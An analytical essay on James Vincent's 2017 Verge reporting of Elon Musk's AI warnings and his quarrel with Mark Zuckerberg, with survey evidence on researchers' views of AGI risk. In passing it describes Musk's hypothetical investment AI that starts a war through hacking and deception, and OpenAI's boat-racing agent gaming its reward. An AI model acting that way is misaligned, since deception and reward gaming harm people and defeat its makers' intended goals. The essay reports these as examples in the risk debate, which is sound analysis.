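# James Vincent's 2017 reporting on Elon Musk's AI warnings and the Musk–Zuckerberg dispute

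## What did Musk and Zuckerberg say about AI in July 2017?

On 15 July 2017, Elon Musk, who ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, told a meeting of US state governors that artificial intelligence threatened civilisation and that governments should regulate it early. On 23 July, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, called such warnings irresponsible. Musk replied on 25 July that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

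James Vincent covered both episodes for The Verge, an American technology news site, and argued that the two men were missing the point. Vincent had joined the site from the British newspaper The Independent, where he edited online science and technology coverage. According to Talking Biz News, he stayed at The Verge for nine years and wrote about AI and machine learning.

### Which AI?

Both men used "AI" to mean several different things. Narrow AI is a system built for one kind of task, such as playing Go or recognising faces. All the AI products of 2017 were narrow. A program that beat champions at Go, for example, could not drive a car or answer a letter. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. It is defined by what it can do and need not be conscious. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans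 in nearly every field.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. The term doesn't cover a disaster that kills a great many people but from which civilisation recovers. Someone can consistently think that narrow AI does a great deal of good and that superintelligence would be an existential risk, which is one reason the 2017 quarrel is harder to judge than it looked at the time.

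### Musk's earlier warnings

Musk had been warning about AI for three years. On 2 August 2014 he recommended a new book on Twitter, *Superintelligence*, in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how machines might overtake human intelligence and whether people could keep control of them afterwards. Musk added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, a report from The Independent republished by the Oxford Martin School, quotes another tweet in which he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system.

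Musk made his most famous remark that October, when he told students at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology symposium that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that in developing it "we're summoning the demon". He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, and is wrong. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, also reported his call for regulation, which most later retellings dropped. *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), whose advisory board Musk had joined some months before, gives a fuller quotation, in which he said he was "increasingly inclined to think" that there should be oversight, perhaps both national and international. Musk had therefore already called for regulation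 before he demanded it in his 2017 remarks to the governors.

Zuckerberg thought all this was alarmist, and on 19 November 2014 he invited Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto, California. *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) gave the first public account of the evening. Two leading researchers from Facebook's new AI laboratory and two other Facebook executives also came. They tried to persuade Musk that he was wrong, but he did not change his mind. Yann LeCun, the head of the laboratory, remembered him saying, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." A few weeks later Musk telephoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who might work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

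Musk continued to warn about AI while investing in it. In 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risks, and helped found OpenAI, a lab that aimed to build superintelligence with safeguards. Metz reported that Musk told researchers at a private conference in California in January 2017 that the world was headed for "either superintelligence or civilization ending". Soon afterwards Musk unveiled Neuralink, a company meant to connect human brains directly to computers.

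### The governors' session, 15 July

Musk spoke in the last session of the National Governors Association's 2017 summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, where Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada interviewed him. AI took up a small part of the hour, which also covered solar power, rockets and electric cars. Early in the conversation, according to the transcript published as The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*, Musk complained that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody goes and kills them, and gave the example of old state laws that made a person with a lantern walk ahead of every automobile. AP reported that he also asked some governors to lift the laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

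Then Sandoval, grinning, asked whether robots were going to take everybody's jobs. Musk answered seriously, starting with AI in general. He said he had seen the most advanced work in the field, but didn't name or describe any of it, and told the governors that people "should be really concerned about it". He thought the public would not react "until people see robots going down the street killing people", because the danger seemed "so ethereal".

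Musk began his case for what he called proactive regulation by describing how governments usually make rules. Bad things happen, the public protests, and after many years a new agency begins to regulate the industry over the companies' objections. Musk accepted that this slow process had been tolerable for cars, aircraft, drugs and food. Faulty products in those industries hurt some people, sometimes many, but not society as a whole, so society could learn from the accidents and write rules. He called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". If humanity might not recover from the first serious accident, governments cannot safely wait for one before they regulate. This reasoning is valid, but it depends on the premise that AI can do damage on that scale, and the governors had little more than Musk's word for that.

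Musk had a second reason for wanting regulators, unrelated to extinction. Companies were racing to build AI because each feared that its rivals would "crush" it if it stayed out. A firm that paused alone to check its work would lose ground, and its shareholders would ask why. Only somebody with authority over "all the teams in the game" could make every firm pause together, so that none fell behind by being cautious. The regulator Musk described would make companies stop until it was convinced that their systems were safe. This strong power would put the burden of proof on the developer, roughly as drug approval does, but Musk did not explain what evidence should convince the regulator.

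Asked about jobs, Musk said that transport, which he put at about 12% of jobs, would be among the first fields to become fully autonomous, but that robots would eventually do "everything", "bar nothing", better than people. He admitted that he did not know what to do about it, and the audience laughed, according to the second transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. His next words were "This is really the scariest problem to me." Press reports, including the NPR story republished in KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, generally applied that phrase to AI itself. In both transcripts it directly follows his remarks about robots and work, so he may well have meant unemployment, or the wider prospect that people will no longer be best at anything.

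John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, returned to the larger claim and asked what a group of political leaders should do about it. Musk first advised them to learn as much as possible. He pointed to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, which had beaten one of the world's best players years before most people expected it. His opponents could not easily dismiss this example. As Metz recounted, even top researchers had thought such a machine was a decade off, and LeCun had called its existence unlikely two weeks before DeepMind announced it. AlphaGo's victory was good evidence that forecasts in the field could be badly wrong, but because it was narrow AI, it was much weaker evidence that general intelligence was near.

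Musk said the greatest danger was "a deep intelligence in the network" rather than a walking robot. Such an intelligence, he said, could start a war with fake news, forged emails and false press releases. In a hypothetical example, which he stressed he did not believe had happened, an investor tells an AI to maximise the value of a share portfolio. The AI could buy shares in arms manufacturers, bet against consumer goods companies, and then start a war. To start the war, it might hack an airline's routing system, route a passenger aircraft over a war zone, and send an anonymous tip that an enemy plane was overhead. Musk had in mind the Malaysian airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Vanian (2017) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* that Musk had told a shorter version in a documentary by Werner Herzog.

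Though it sounds like a film plot, the story is structured like a serious argument. The machine pursues an ordinary commercial goal without hatred or any wish for war, but nobody has told it what it must not do, and war happens to be profitable. It is dangerous because its abilities are so broad. It has to understand markets, break into computers, deceive soldiers and predict how governments will respond. No trading program in 2017 could do anything like this. The example therefore concerns AGI at the least, although a listener could easily have mistaken it for a warning about the software that investment funds already used.

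Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, made the sharpest objection of the afternoon. He had spent much of his time in office removing regulations and was surprised to hear Musk propose new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He said that if somebody described a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, people would want to ban it, and then nobody would have natural gas. He also asked what the rules would contain beyond an instruction to slow down. Musk himself had made much the same complaint about the lantern and the automobile.

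Musk softened his position somewhat in his answer to Ducey. He said a regulatory agency's first task would be to "gain insight", because the government then had none, and that rules to protect the public would come later. By the end he was "just talking about making sure that there is awareness at the government level", which is much milder than a regulator that holds companies back until it is satisfied. He had already told Hickenlooper that learning came first, and the two proposals can be stages of one plan, so this was not quite a reversal. But he never told Ducey what the later rules would be.

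Musk also dismissed the fear that regulation would drive the industry to China. Boeing had not moved there to escape aviation rules, he said, and AI companies would not either. This addresses American firms that might leave, but not Chinese firms, which are part of the race he described and which a US agency cannot slow down. He had spoken of international oversight in 2014 but did not raise it again in Providence.

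Hickenlooper said of the governors' reaction that "you could have heard a pin drop." Several researchers were less impressed, and said so within days.

### Zuckerberg's answer and Musk's reply

On Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg took questions on Facebook Live from his back garden. One viewer had watched an interview in which Musk named AI as his biggest fear for the future, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. International Business Times UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'* quoted his answer at length. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic by temperament, especially about AI. He did not understand "people who are naysayers and try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and he called their attitude "pretty irresponsible". He did not name Musk in the quoted passage, but he was clearly responding to him.

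Zuckerberg defended AI by pointing to its practical benefits. He said it was already helping doctors diagnose diseases and match patients with drugs, and that it would bring better care to people who had gone without. Car accidents were still among the leading causes of death, and self-driving cars might eliminate them. He acknowledged that any technology can be used for good or bad and that "you need to be careful about how you build it", but he rejected the call to slow down. Anyone arguing against AI, he said, was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis, and he did not see how people could do that "in good conscience".

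Zuckerberg's concern is a real one, because delaying a technology that will save lives means more people die. But he moved from "slowing down" to "arguing against AI", which are different positions. People can want inspectors at aircraft factories without being against flying. Musk had already dealt with this point in Providence, when he observed that hardly anybody wants to abolish the Federal Aviation Administration and trust manufacturers not to cut corners.

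Early on Tuesday 25 July, a Twitter user sent Musk a link to an article about Zuckerberg's comments, and he replied: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." The 2014 dinner was presumably one of those talks. *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Samuelson, 2017) reports that when another user asked for a well-argued essay that might win over sceptics, Musk answered that a film on the subject was coming soon. The Verge's *Elon Musk dismisses Mark Zuckerberg's understanding of AI threat as 'limited'* notes that he did link approvingly to an article on superintelligence by Tim Urban. That evening Zuckerberg published a post on the promise of AI for medicine and driving, in which he mentioned that a Facebook research paper had just won an award. Vanian read it as an answer to the word "limited".

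### The disagreement, and what it left out

Musk and Zuckerberg hardly differed about the AI that existed in 2017. Zuckerberg looked forward to self-driving cars, and Musk was building them and had told the governors that almost every new car would be autonomous within ten years. They did not really argue about superintelligence, because Zuckerberg never addressed it. He gave no reason to think that such a system was impossible, far off, or easy to control. His examples were all of narrow AI, whose benefits are not evidence either way about the dangers of something much more capable.

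They did disagree about whether to slow down. Zuckerberg objected that delay would allow accidents and illnesses that AI might have prevented, while Musk feared a mistake that nobody could undo. Weighing these harms would require some idea of how likely the catastrophe was and how long the pause would last, and neither man gave a figure for either. It would matter even more whether the regulator held back all AI development or only work towards AGI, but Musk never made that distinction and Zuckerberg did not ask him to. If it held back only work towards AGI, medical software and safer cars could go ahead, and most of Zuckerberg's objection would no longer apply.

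Both also left out most of the harms from AI that was already in use or close to it. Musk mentioned lost jobs and fake news, but as things that far more powerful machines would cause later. He did not mention the fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla's autonomous driving technology was in use. Zuckerberg did not discuss the software that chose what Facebook's users saw. Neither spoke of programs that treat people unfairly because of their race or sex, or of governments that use face recognition to watch their citizens. Concern about surveillance was already public. The Independent's report of the "demon" speech in 2014 had cited Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, on what might follow if computers learned to recognise faces. In April 2018, Zuckerberg told the US Congress, in testimony that Metz quoted, that many of Facebook's own AI systems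 "make decisions in ways that people don't really understand".

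## What did Vincent report, and what did he argue?

Vincent wrote about Musk's speech for The Verge on 17 July, two days after Musk gave it, and about the quarrel with Zuckerberg on 25 July. Both articles are short news reports that turn into criticism about halfway through. Together they contain an argument, though Vincent never set it out formally.

### The article of 17 July

Vincent began by reporting the speech fairly. He wrote that Musk had repeated a familiar warning but now put more weight on what governments should do about it, and he quoted Musk's case for proactive regulation. Some outlets reported only the speech. Vision Systems Design's *Artificial intelligence a risk to human civilization, says Elon Musk* (2017), for example, included Musk's main quotations but no dissenting views.

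Vincent wrote that Musk was talking about AGI, "some conscious, super-intelligent entity" of the sort found in science-fiction films, rather than the AI that Google, Uber and Microsoft were using. He granted that Musk "and many AI researchers" expected work on existing AI to lead to AGI eventually, but added that plenty of scientists doubted this would ever happen, especially within the lifetime of anyone now living. His distinction between the two kinds of AI was the most useful part of the article, because Musk had moved between them in Providence without saying so.

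Vincent then cited two researchers who had responded on Twitter. David Ha, of the Google Brain laboratory, was "more concerned about" people using machine learning to "mask unethical human activities". In machine learning, a program works out rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Suppose a bank wants to refuse loans to people from certain districts. It could train a program on its past refusals and then tell applicants that the computer had decided. Ha ranked this kind of worry above Musk's, but he did not deny Musk's. Keefer (2017) quoted the same remark in *Unregulated AI Can Be a Danger to Humanity, Elon Musk Says* and wrote that Ha disagreed with Musk "to a degree", which seems right.

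François Chollet, also at Google, had created Keras, a popular tool for building neural networks, the type of machine-learning program behind most recent advances. He replied that AI "makes a few existing threats worse" but that it was unclear whether it created any new ones. He thought the greatest threat was arguably the control of whole populations through targeted messages and armies of propaganda bots. AI Business' *AI Scientists reaction to Elon Musk* (2017) called his reply a rebuttal, but his fear overlaps with one of Musk's. Musk had told the governors that an AI might start a war with fake news and forged emails, though he expected the machine to act on its own, while Chollet expected people to send the propaganda. Chollet also noted that propaganda on this scale does not require machine learning. If so, it is an awkward example of a danger from AI, and a law on AI might not cover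 it.

Vincent ended by reporting that US courts were already using algorithms produced by machine learning to help sentence criminals. He added that researchers were warning that the Trump administration's lack of interest in AI, and in science generally, would leave much of the field without scrutiny.

*Elon Musk Warns Nation's Governors of Looming AI Threat, Calls for Regulations* (Higgins, 2017), published in The Wall Street Journal, reported that Musk had made nearly the same complaint about the government's lack of insight. An agency that knew how companies and courts were using AI would have been a good start for both Vincent's purposes and Musk's. Vincent did not mention this agreement.

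Other journalists drew Vincent's contrast without taking sides so firmly. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* quoted an expert who said that today's "stupid AI" was what needed regulating, but the magazine's writer also called Musk's concern "far from delusional", since AI might one day be able to improve itself. Vincent was fairly close to that position on 17 July, but was less patient eight days later.

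### The article of 25 July

Vincent opened the second article by joking that the war between AI and humanity might be a long way off, but the war between tech billionaires was just beginning. The line under the headline called for somebody to fetch Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. Vincent also mocked Zuckerberg's question-and-answer session as "totally-normal-and-not-running-for-political-office", a reference to rumours that Zuckerberg had political ambitions. The jokes are good, but a reader laughing at two rich men trading insults may easily assume that neither has a case. In the opening joke, Vincent also took for granted that the danger was distant, which Musk disputed.

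Vincent wrote that Musk's warning "doesn't hold much water within the AI community". He cited Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher who wrote *The Master Algorithm* and had responded to Musk on Twitter with the single word "Sigh". Domingos told Wired that he and others had tried and failed to teach Musk about "real vs. imaginary dangers of AI". One researcher's reaction is thin evidence of what a whole field thinks. Vincent also quoted two other researchers, Ha and Chollet, but neither called the danger imaginary in the remarks he quoted.

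Vincent had also written on 17 July that many AI researchers shared Musk's expectation of AGI, but he left this out on 25 July. The two articles are logically consistent, because someone can expect AGI and still find Musk's way of talking about it absurd. But people who read only the later article would not have learned that part of the field agreed with Musk about anything. Vincent did tell them where to find Musk's case. He explained that the Tim Urban essay Musk had recommended covers much the same ground as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and that both describe ways existing AI could develop into superintelligence, including through exponential growth in computing power. He did not say what was wrong with this reasoning.

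Instead he turned to the threats that, in his words, "already affect us today". According to The Verge's article, experts frequently pointed out that AI:

- can amplify racist and sexist prejudices;
- could upend society by putting millions of people out of work;
- is set to increase inequality;
- will serve authoritarian governments as a tool of control.

Vincent did not explain how any of these would come about, though prejudice is easy to explain. If a company has treated women unfairly in hiring, a program trained on its past decisions will tend to repeat that unfairness with every applicant it handles.

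Vincent's verbs don't quite match his introduction to the list. He described only prejudice as something AI can do now. He put unemployment, greater inequality and authoritarian control in the future, with "could", "is set to" and "will". These still count as present harms if the term includes damage from AI that is close to use, but then the contrast with Musk is one of degree. The harms on Vincent's list had visible beginnings, while the danger Musk described required a machine that nobody had built. But forecasting that millions would lose their jobs also meant guessing how fast the technology would improve.

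Next Vincent criticised Zuckerberg. He called Zuckerberg's hopes for health care and road safety "heartening", but wrote that to focus only on the good was "as limited as focusing only on the threat". This applied Musk's insult, "limited", to both men. The word "only" was a little unfair to them, because Zuckerberg had said that people must be careful how they build AI, and Musk had also acknowledged AI's benefits. *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) reported in early August that Musk objected to "straw man" coverage of his views and said he saw great benefits in AI and did not want its development stopped.

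After observing that Musk and Zuckerberg probably had more influence over his readers' lives than most politicians do, Vincent closed by advising people to combine the two men's approaches "and probably listen less to tech billionaires in the process". People can reasonably object when rich men's opinions get more attention than their knowledge deserves, but that doesn't show which of the opinions is false. Ha and Chollet, researchers whom Vincent preferred, worked for Google, one of the firms that Musk's regulator might have held back. Nothing suggests that this influenced what they wrote, but if business interests are a reason to discount Musk and Zuckerberg, they are also a small reason to discount Google's staff.

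### The argument step by step

Put together, the two articles contain roughly the following argument. Vincent states every step in some form except number 6.

1. Musk's warning concerns AGI or superintelligence, and not the AI in use in 2017.
2. Plenty of scientists doubt that anyone will build such a system soon, or ever, and AI researchers regard Musk's comments as alarmist.
3. So the danger that Musk describes is imaginary (from 1 and 2).
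4. AI already in use or close to use causes real harms, or soon will: prejudice, unemployment, inequality and authoritarian control.
5. Real dangers need solutions more than imaginary ones do.
6. *Unstated:* attention is scarce, so the public and governments can give time to an imaginary danger only by taking it from the real ones.
7. So Musk's warning directs attention to the wrong danger (from 3, 4, 5 and 6).
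8. Zuckerberg speaks only of benefits, and so overlooks the real harms as well.
9. So both men miss the point, and people should listen to them less (from 7 and 8).

The step from 2 to 3 is the weakest. If plenty of scientists doubt that AGI will arrive, others presumably expect it, and Vincent had said as much on 17 July. Doubt on that scale shows that the danger is uncertain, or perhaps remote, but not imaginary. Homeowners who think a fire unlikely do not call it imaginary, and most buy insurance. If the danger is only uncertain, premise 5 is not enough to reach the conclusion. Vincent would also have had to weigh a small or unknown chance of an enormous loss against smaller, nearly certain losses, which he did not attempt.

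The argument also needs the unstated premise that talk of existential risk takes attention away from present harms. This is now usually called the distraction claim. Without it, a government could regulate sentencing software and prepare for AGI at the same time, and Musk's only fault would be that he left things out. If the premise is true, every headline about killer robots harms people who have no part in the dispute. Vincent came closest to stating it when he wrote that real dangers need real solutions, "not just sci-fi speculation", though "not just" leaves room for some speculation. He may have thought the premise too obvious to state. But it is a claim about how people behave, and the opposite is possible. Someone who first hears about AI from an alarming speech may go on to ask how the courts are using it.

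A more modest version of the argument omits the scarcity premise and the word "imaginary". In this version, AI was already doing harm or about to, and the debate was incomplete because the two most famous people discussing AI had little to say about most of that harm. This version is sound, but it gives Musk a reason to say more, not to stop warning about superintelligence.

### Points on which Vincent was unfair or unclear

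Vincent was wrong to use the word "conscious" in his 17 July article. The machine in Musk's story about the share portfolio would be just as dangerous if it felt nothing. Metz described superintelligence as technology that can "actually outthink humans", without mentioning consciousness. By adding consciousness, Vincent made Musk's claim look less likely than it was, because a reader who believes that no machine will ever be conscious has a reason to dismiss a danger that does not depend on it.

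The description became cruder as it spread. InsideHook's *Elon Musk Warns Governors to Regulate AI Before It's Too Late* (2017), which drew on The Verge, said on the same day that Musk was worried about "the typical futuristic sentient robots portrayed in science-fiction". Musk is partly to blame, because he had talked about demons and about robots killing people in the street. Snopes observed that his warning, intentionally or not, made some people think of Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and sets out to destroy humanity. Vincent used the name Skynet in both articles.

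He also overstated the contrast between Musk and the experts. He listed unemployment among the dangers that experts raise while Musk talks about doomsday, but Musk had talked to the governors about jobs too. Higgins's article carried the warning about "all human jobs" directly under its headline, and SiliconANGLE's *Once again, Elon Musk says if AI isn't regulated soon* (2017) mentioned "huge job losses" before the existential threat. Neither of Vincent's articles mentioned Musk's remarks on jobs. His criticism is stronger on prejudice and authoritarian control, which Musk did not discuss in Providence.

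Vincent's closing advice to combine Musk's approach with Zuckerberg's is harder to make sense of. If Musk's danger is imaginary, it is not clear what his approach has to offer. The more likely reading is that by Musk's "approach" Vincent meant the caution and the demand for early rules, which he wanted governments to apply to the AI they already had. This fits the end of the 17 July article, where he complained that sentencing algorithms and much else would escape scrutiny. On this reading, he would be accepting Musk's case for proactive regulation and changing only what it applied to, which is a more interesting position than the jokes suggest. A less likely reading is that he was dismissing only the film version of the risk, "some Skynet-style doomsday machine", and would have taken a more sober account seriously. He never described such an account, and he presented the film version as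 what Musk was saying.

### Large claims in August and October

Vincent did his best work when a claim concerned a machine that already existed. In August 2017, a program built by OpenAI beat a leading professional, Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, at the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote on Twitter that the game was "vastly more complex" than chess and Go. In *Did Elon Musk's AI champ destroy humans at video games?*, The Verge compared that claim with what the program had done.

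Musk was right about the full game. Two teams of five players choose from more than 100 characters with different skills, and much of what the other side does is hidden. But OpenAI's program had played one against one, and both it and Ishutin had to use the same fairly simple character, Shadow Fiend. The program also received data directly from the game, including exact distances, which human players must judge by eye. Andreas Theodorou, who researched AI for games at the University of Bath, said this was a real advantage because a player has to know precisely how far an attack will reach. Greg Brockman of OpenAI confirmed that the program used this data and that its makers had chosen its items in advance. Other players later beat it with odd tactics it had never encountered.

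Upcomer's *Elon Musk's OpenAI bot beats top Dota 2 players* quotes OpenAI's announcement, which specified one-on-one matches, a condition Musk left out of his boast. The announcement also said that the program had learned the game "from scratch", which was not quite true if people had chosen its items. In The Verge, Brockman responded that the program could have learned to read the screen, but that this would have taken time to solve a problem researchers had already solved. He thought it more important that the program had learned nearly everything else by playing against earlier versions of itself for two weeks. It had even discovered how to feint, starting an attack and cancelling it at the last moment so that the opponent would dodge needlessly.

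The article fairly judged the victory a real step, but probably a smaller one than Google's at Go. Its list of the program's limits was accurate in 2017 but a poor guide to what the program's successors could do two years later. Brockman hoped to win at five against five within a year. According to The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*, OpenAI's programs beat semi-professional teams and then a team from the top 0.05% of players before losing soundly. Fortune (2019) reported that they beat a professional team in April 2019, narrowly in the first game and easily in the second. That was 20 months after the match with Ishutin, and the system was still narrow AI.

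In October, Vincent interviewed LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, for The Verge. They discussed a story from that summer that Facebook had shut down two chatbots after the bots invented their own language. Snopes traced the story to a "somewhat dry" post that the laboratory had published on 14 June about programs designed to talk with people. The chatbots had been practising negotiation with each other and had drifted into a repetitive shorthand, because nothing in their training rewarded them for using normal English. The researchers changed the set-up so that the chatbots would keep to it. Vincent correctly treated the alarming version as a misreading of the research.

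LeCun told Vincent that machines were better than people at certain tasks but did not come close to a rat in general intelligence. He thought AI carried real risks, but not those of the *Terminator* films, which he did not see arising in the near or medium term. Other researchers could check his comparison with a rat because it was a judgement about the machines of 2017, but his claim about the medium term was a forecast from an employee of Zuckerberg's who had already been wrong about AlphaGo.

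## Was Vincent right to treat Musk's warning as imaginary?

Vincent supported his claim that Musk's warning "doesn't hold much water within the AI community" mainly with Pedro Domingos's "Sigh". He could have made a stronger case, because other well-known researchers agreed with Domingos and one had numbers to support this view.

### What researchers believed in 2017

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told Discover that Musk's remarks were alarmist. He had recently surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, and most of them thought machines as smart as people were at least 50 years away. Walsh concluded that the problem did not need immediate attention. He expected the researchers already working on safeguards to finish in time.

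Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was blunter. At an Amazon conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, he spoke after a debate about superintelligence and argued that AI was still too limited to justify so much worry. Metz reported Etzioni's view that the people on Musk's side were philosophers, social scientists and writers. Among AI scientists, Etzioni said, the idea of starting to worry now was "very much a fringe argument".

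Etzioni was describing what a profession believed, which a survey can check. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had reported such a survey in May 2017, two months before Vincent wrote. The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) responded in May and June 2016. The main question asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a stricter standard than AGI, so the respondents would presumably have expected AGI sooner.

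Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of such machines within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. That is close to what Walsh found. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of his, apparently the same one, in which the median AI expert predicted a 50% chance by 2061. That was 44 years away, slightly sooner than he told Discover. These results support Vincent on timing, since most researchers did not expect anything like AGI soon.

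But the survey's respondents also estimated how likely the long-run effect on humanity was to be good or bad. Their median probabilities were 25% for a good outcome, 20% for an extremely good one, 10% for a bad one and 5% for "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". Multiplying that 5% by the even chance that the machines arrive within 45 years gives about 2.5%, or one in forty. This is a rough estimate because it assumes the danger is the same whenever they arrive, but a one in forty chance of an outcome that bad is too high to dismiss as imaginary.

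In the same survey, 48% of respondents wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, and only 12% wanted less. This makes the word "fringe" hard to justify, although the question covered AI's risks in general and some respondents may have been thinking of biased software.

The survey's dates are less reliable than its findings about researchers' attitudes. Respondents gave even odds of machines that could do every task within 45 years, but some were asked instead about every occupation, which is logically much the same thing, and their answer was 122 years. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those from North America in 74. People whose answers vary this much do not know when AGI will arrive. But Vincent made a claim about what the AI community thought, and the survey is far better evidence of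 that than a sigh.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an earlier survey, which put similar questions to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median answer gave even odds that a machine able to do most jobs as well as a typical person would exist by 2040 to 2050, and the experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. Bostrom had a stake in the answer because he wrote the book Musk recommended.

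### Near, dangerous or urgent?

In his articles, Vincent conflated three questions: whether AGI was near, whether it would be dangerous, and whether anyone should act now. The experts who discussed Musk's warning in 2017 and 2018 gave different combinations of answers to these questions.

| | Is it near? | Would it be dangerous? | Should people act now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oren Etzioni | No, today's systems are too limited | Treats the hostile machine as fiction | No new regulator, but research on AI that monitors other AI |
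| Toby Walsh | No, at least 50 years | Not if safety research succeeds | Regulate the AI that already exists |
| Martin Ford, author of *Rise of the Robots* | No, probably 30 to 50 years or more | Yes, the concern is legitimate | No, partly because of competition with China |
| Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind | No, decades | Serious enough to prepare for | Yes, use the time to prepare |

All four thought AGI was distant, and only Etzioni came close to calling the danger imaginary. Walsh was relaxed because he expected other people to solve the problem, but that requires someone to fund their work early enough. Hassabis told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He accepted that the threat had not arrived, but wanted to use "the downtime, when things are calm, to prepare". He shared Vincent's view of the timing, but his conclusion was much closer to Musk's.

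There was already some evidence on the second question. Metz described a system that OpenAI had trained to win as many points as possible in a boat-racing video game. It won points by spinning in circles, hitting stone walls and ramming other boats. Nobody was hurt, and a racing game is very different from a war. But the fault was similar to the one in Musk's story about the share portfolio. The program followed the goal its makers had set, which was not the goal they meant to set.

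### What has changed since

Researchers now forecast high-level machine intelligence sooner than they did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a 2023 survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. According to the same review, forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they made the forecast, so a nearer date is weak evidence by itself.

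Their view of the danger has changed less. The 2023 survey reached 2,778 researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that one survey question asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because some people gave much higher figures. The *FAQ* from AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says that four versions of the question produced similar results, except for one that gave 10%.

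Not everyone accepts these surveys. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because of how the questions were framed, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a summer 2024 survey in which a University College London team avoided suggesting an answer by asking more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% put existential risk first. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the researchers saw more benefits than risks in AI, while 9% saw more risks than benefits.

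The two results are compatible. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about something much more likely, such as fraud or lost jobs. The London survey supports Vincent's ranking of the dangers and is the best evidence on his side, but it doesn't support calling Musk's warning "imaginary".

Opinion may have shifted again since. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers can want a slower pace without expecting extinction, and the result depends on who answered. But the survey still bears on the dispute with Musk, because Zuckerberg had called slowing down questionable in 2017.

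AI has also advanced faster than many forecasts predicted. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could do it in 2022. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave only a 30% chance. By November 2026, mathematicians had used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. That month, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased versions of its Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, though the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power.

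None of this proves that superintelligence is close, and some researchers still expect a long wait. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists forecasts by well-known figures, including Musk, who expects AGI in 2029. It lists Yann LeCun, whom Vincent had interviewed in 2017, as the most sceptical, with AGI arriving between 2040 and 2050 or later. Even LeCun's range begins about 20 years before the date the median AI expert had given Walsh.

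Experts also think AI is more dangerous if it improves quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put it at 2% if progress is slow, and the experts thought it roughly five times as likely if progress is rapid. Anyone who underestimated in 2017 how fast AI would improve therefore probably underestimated the danger too.

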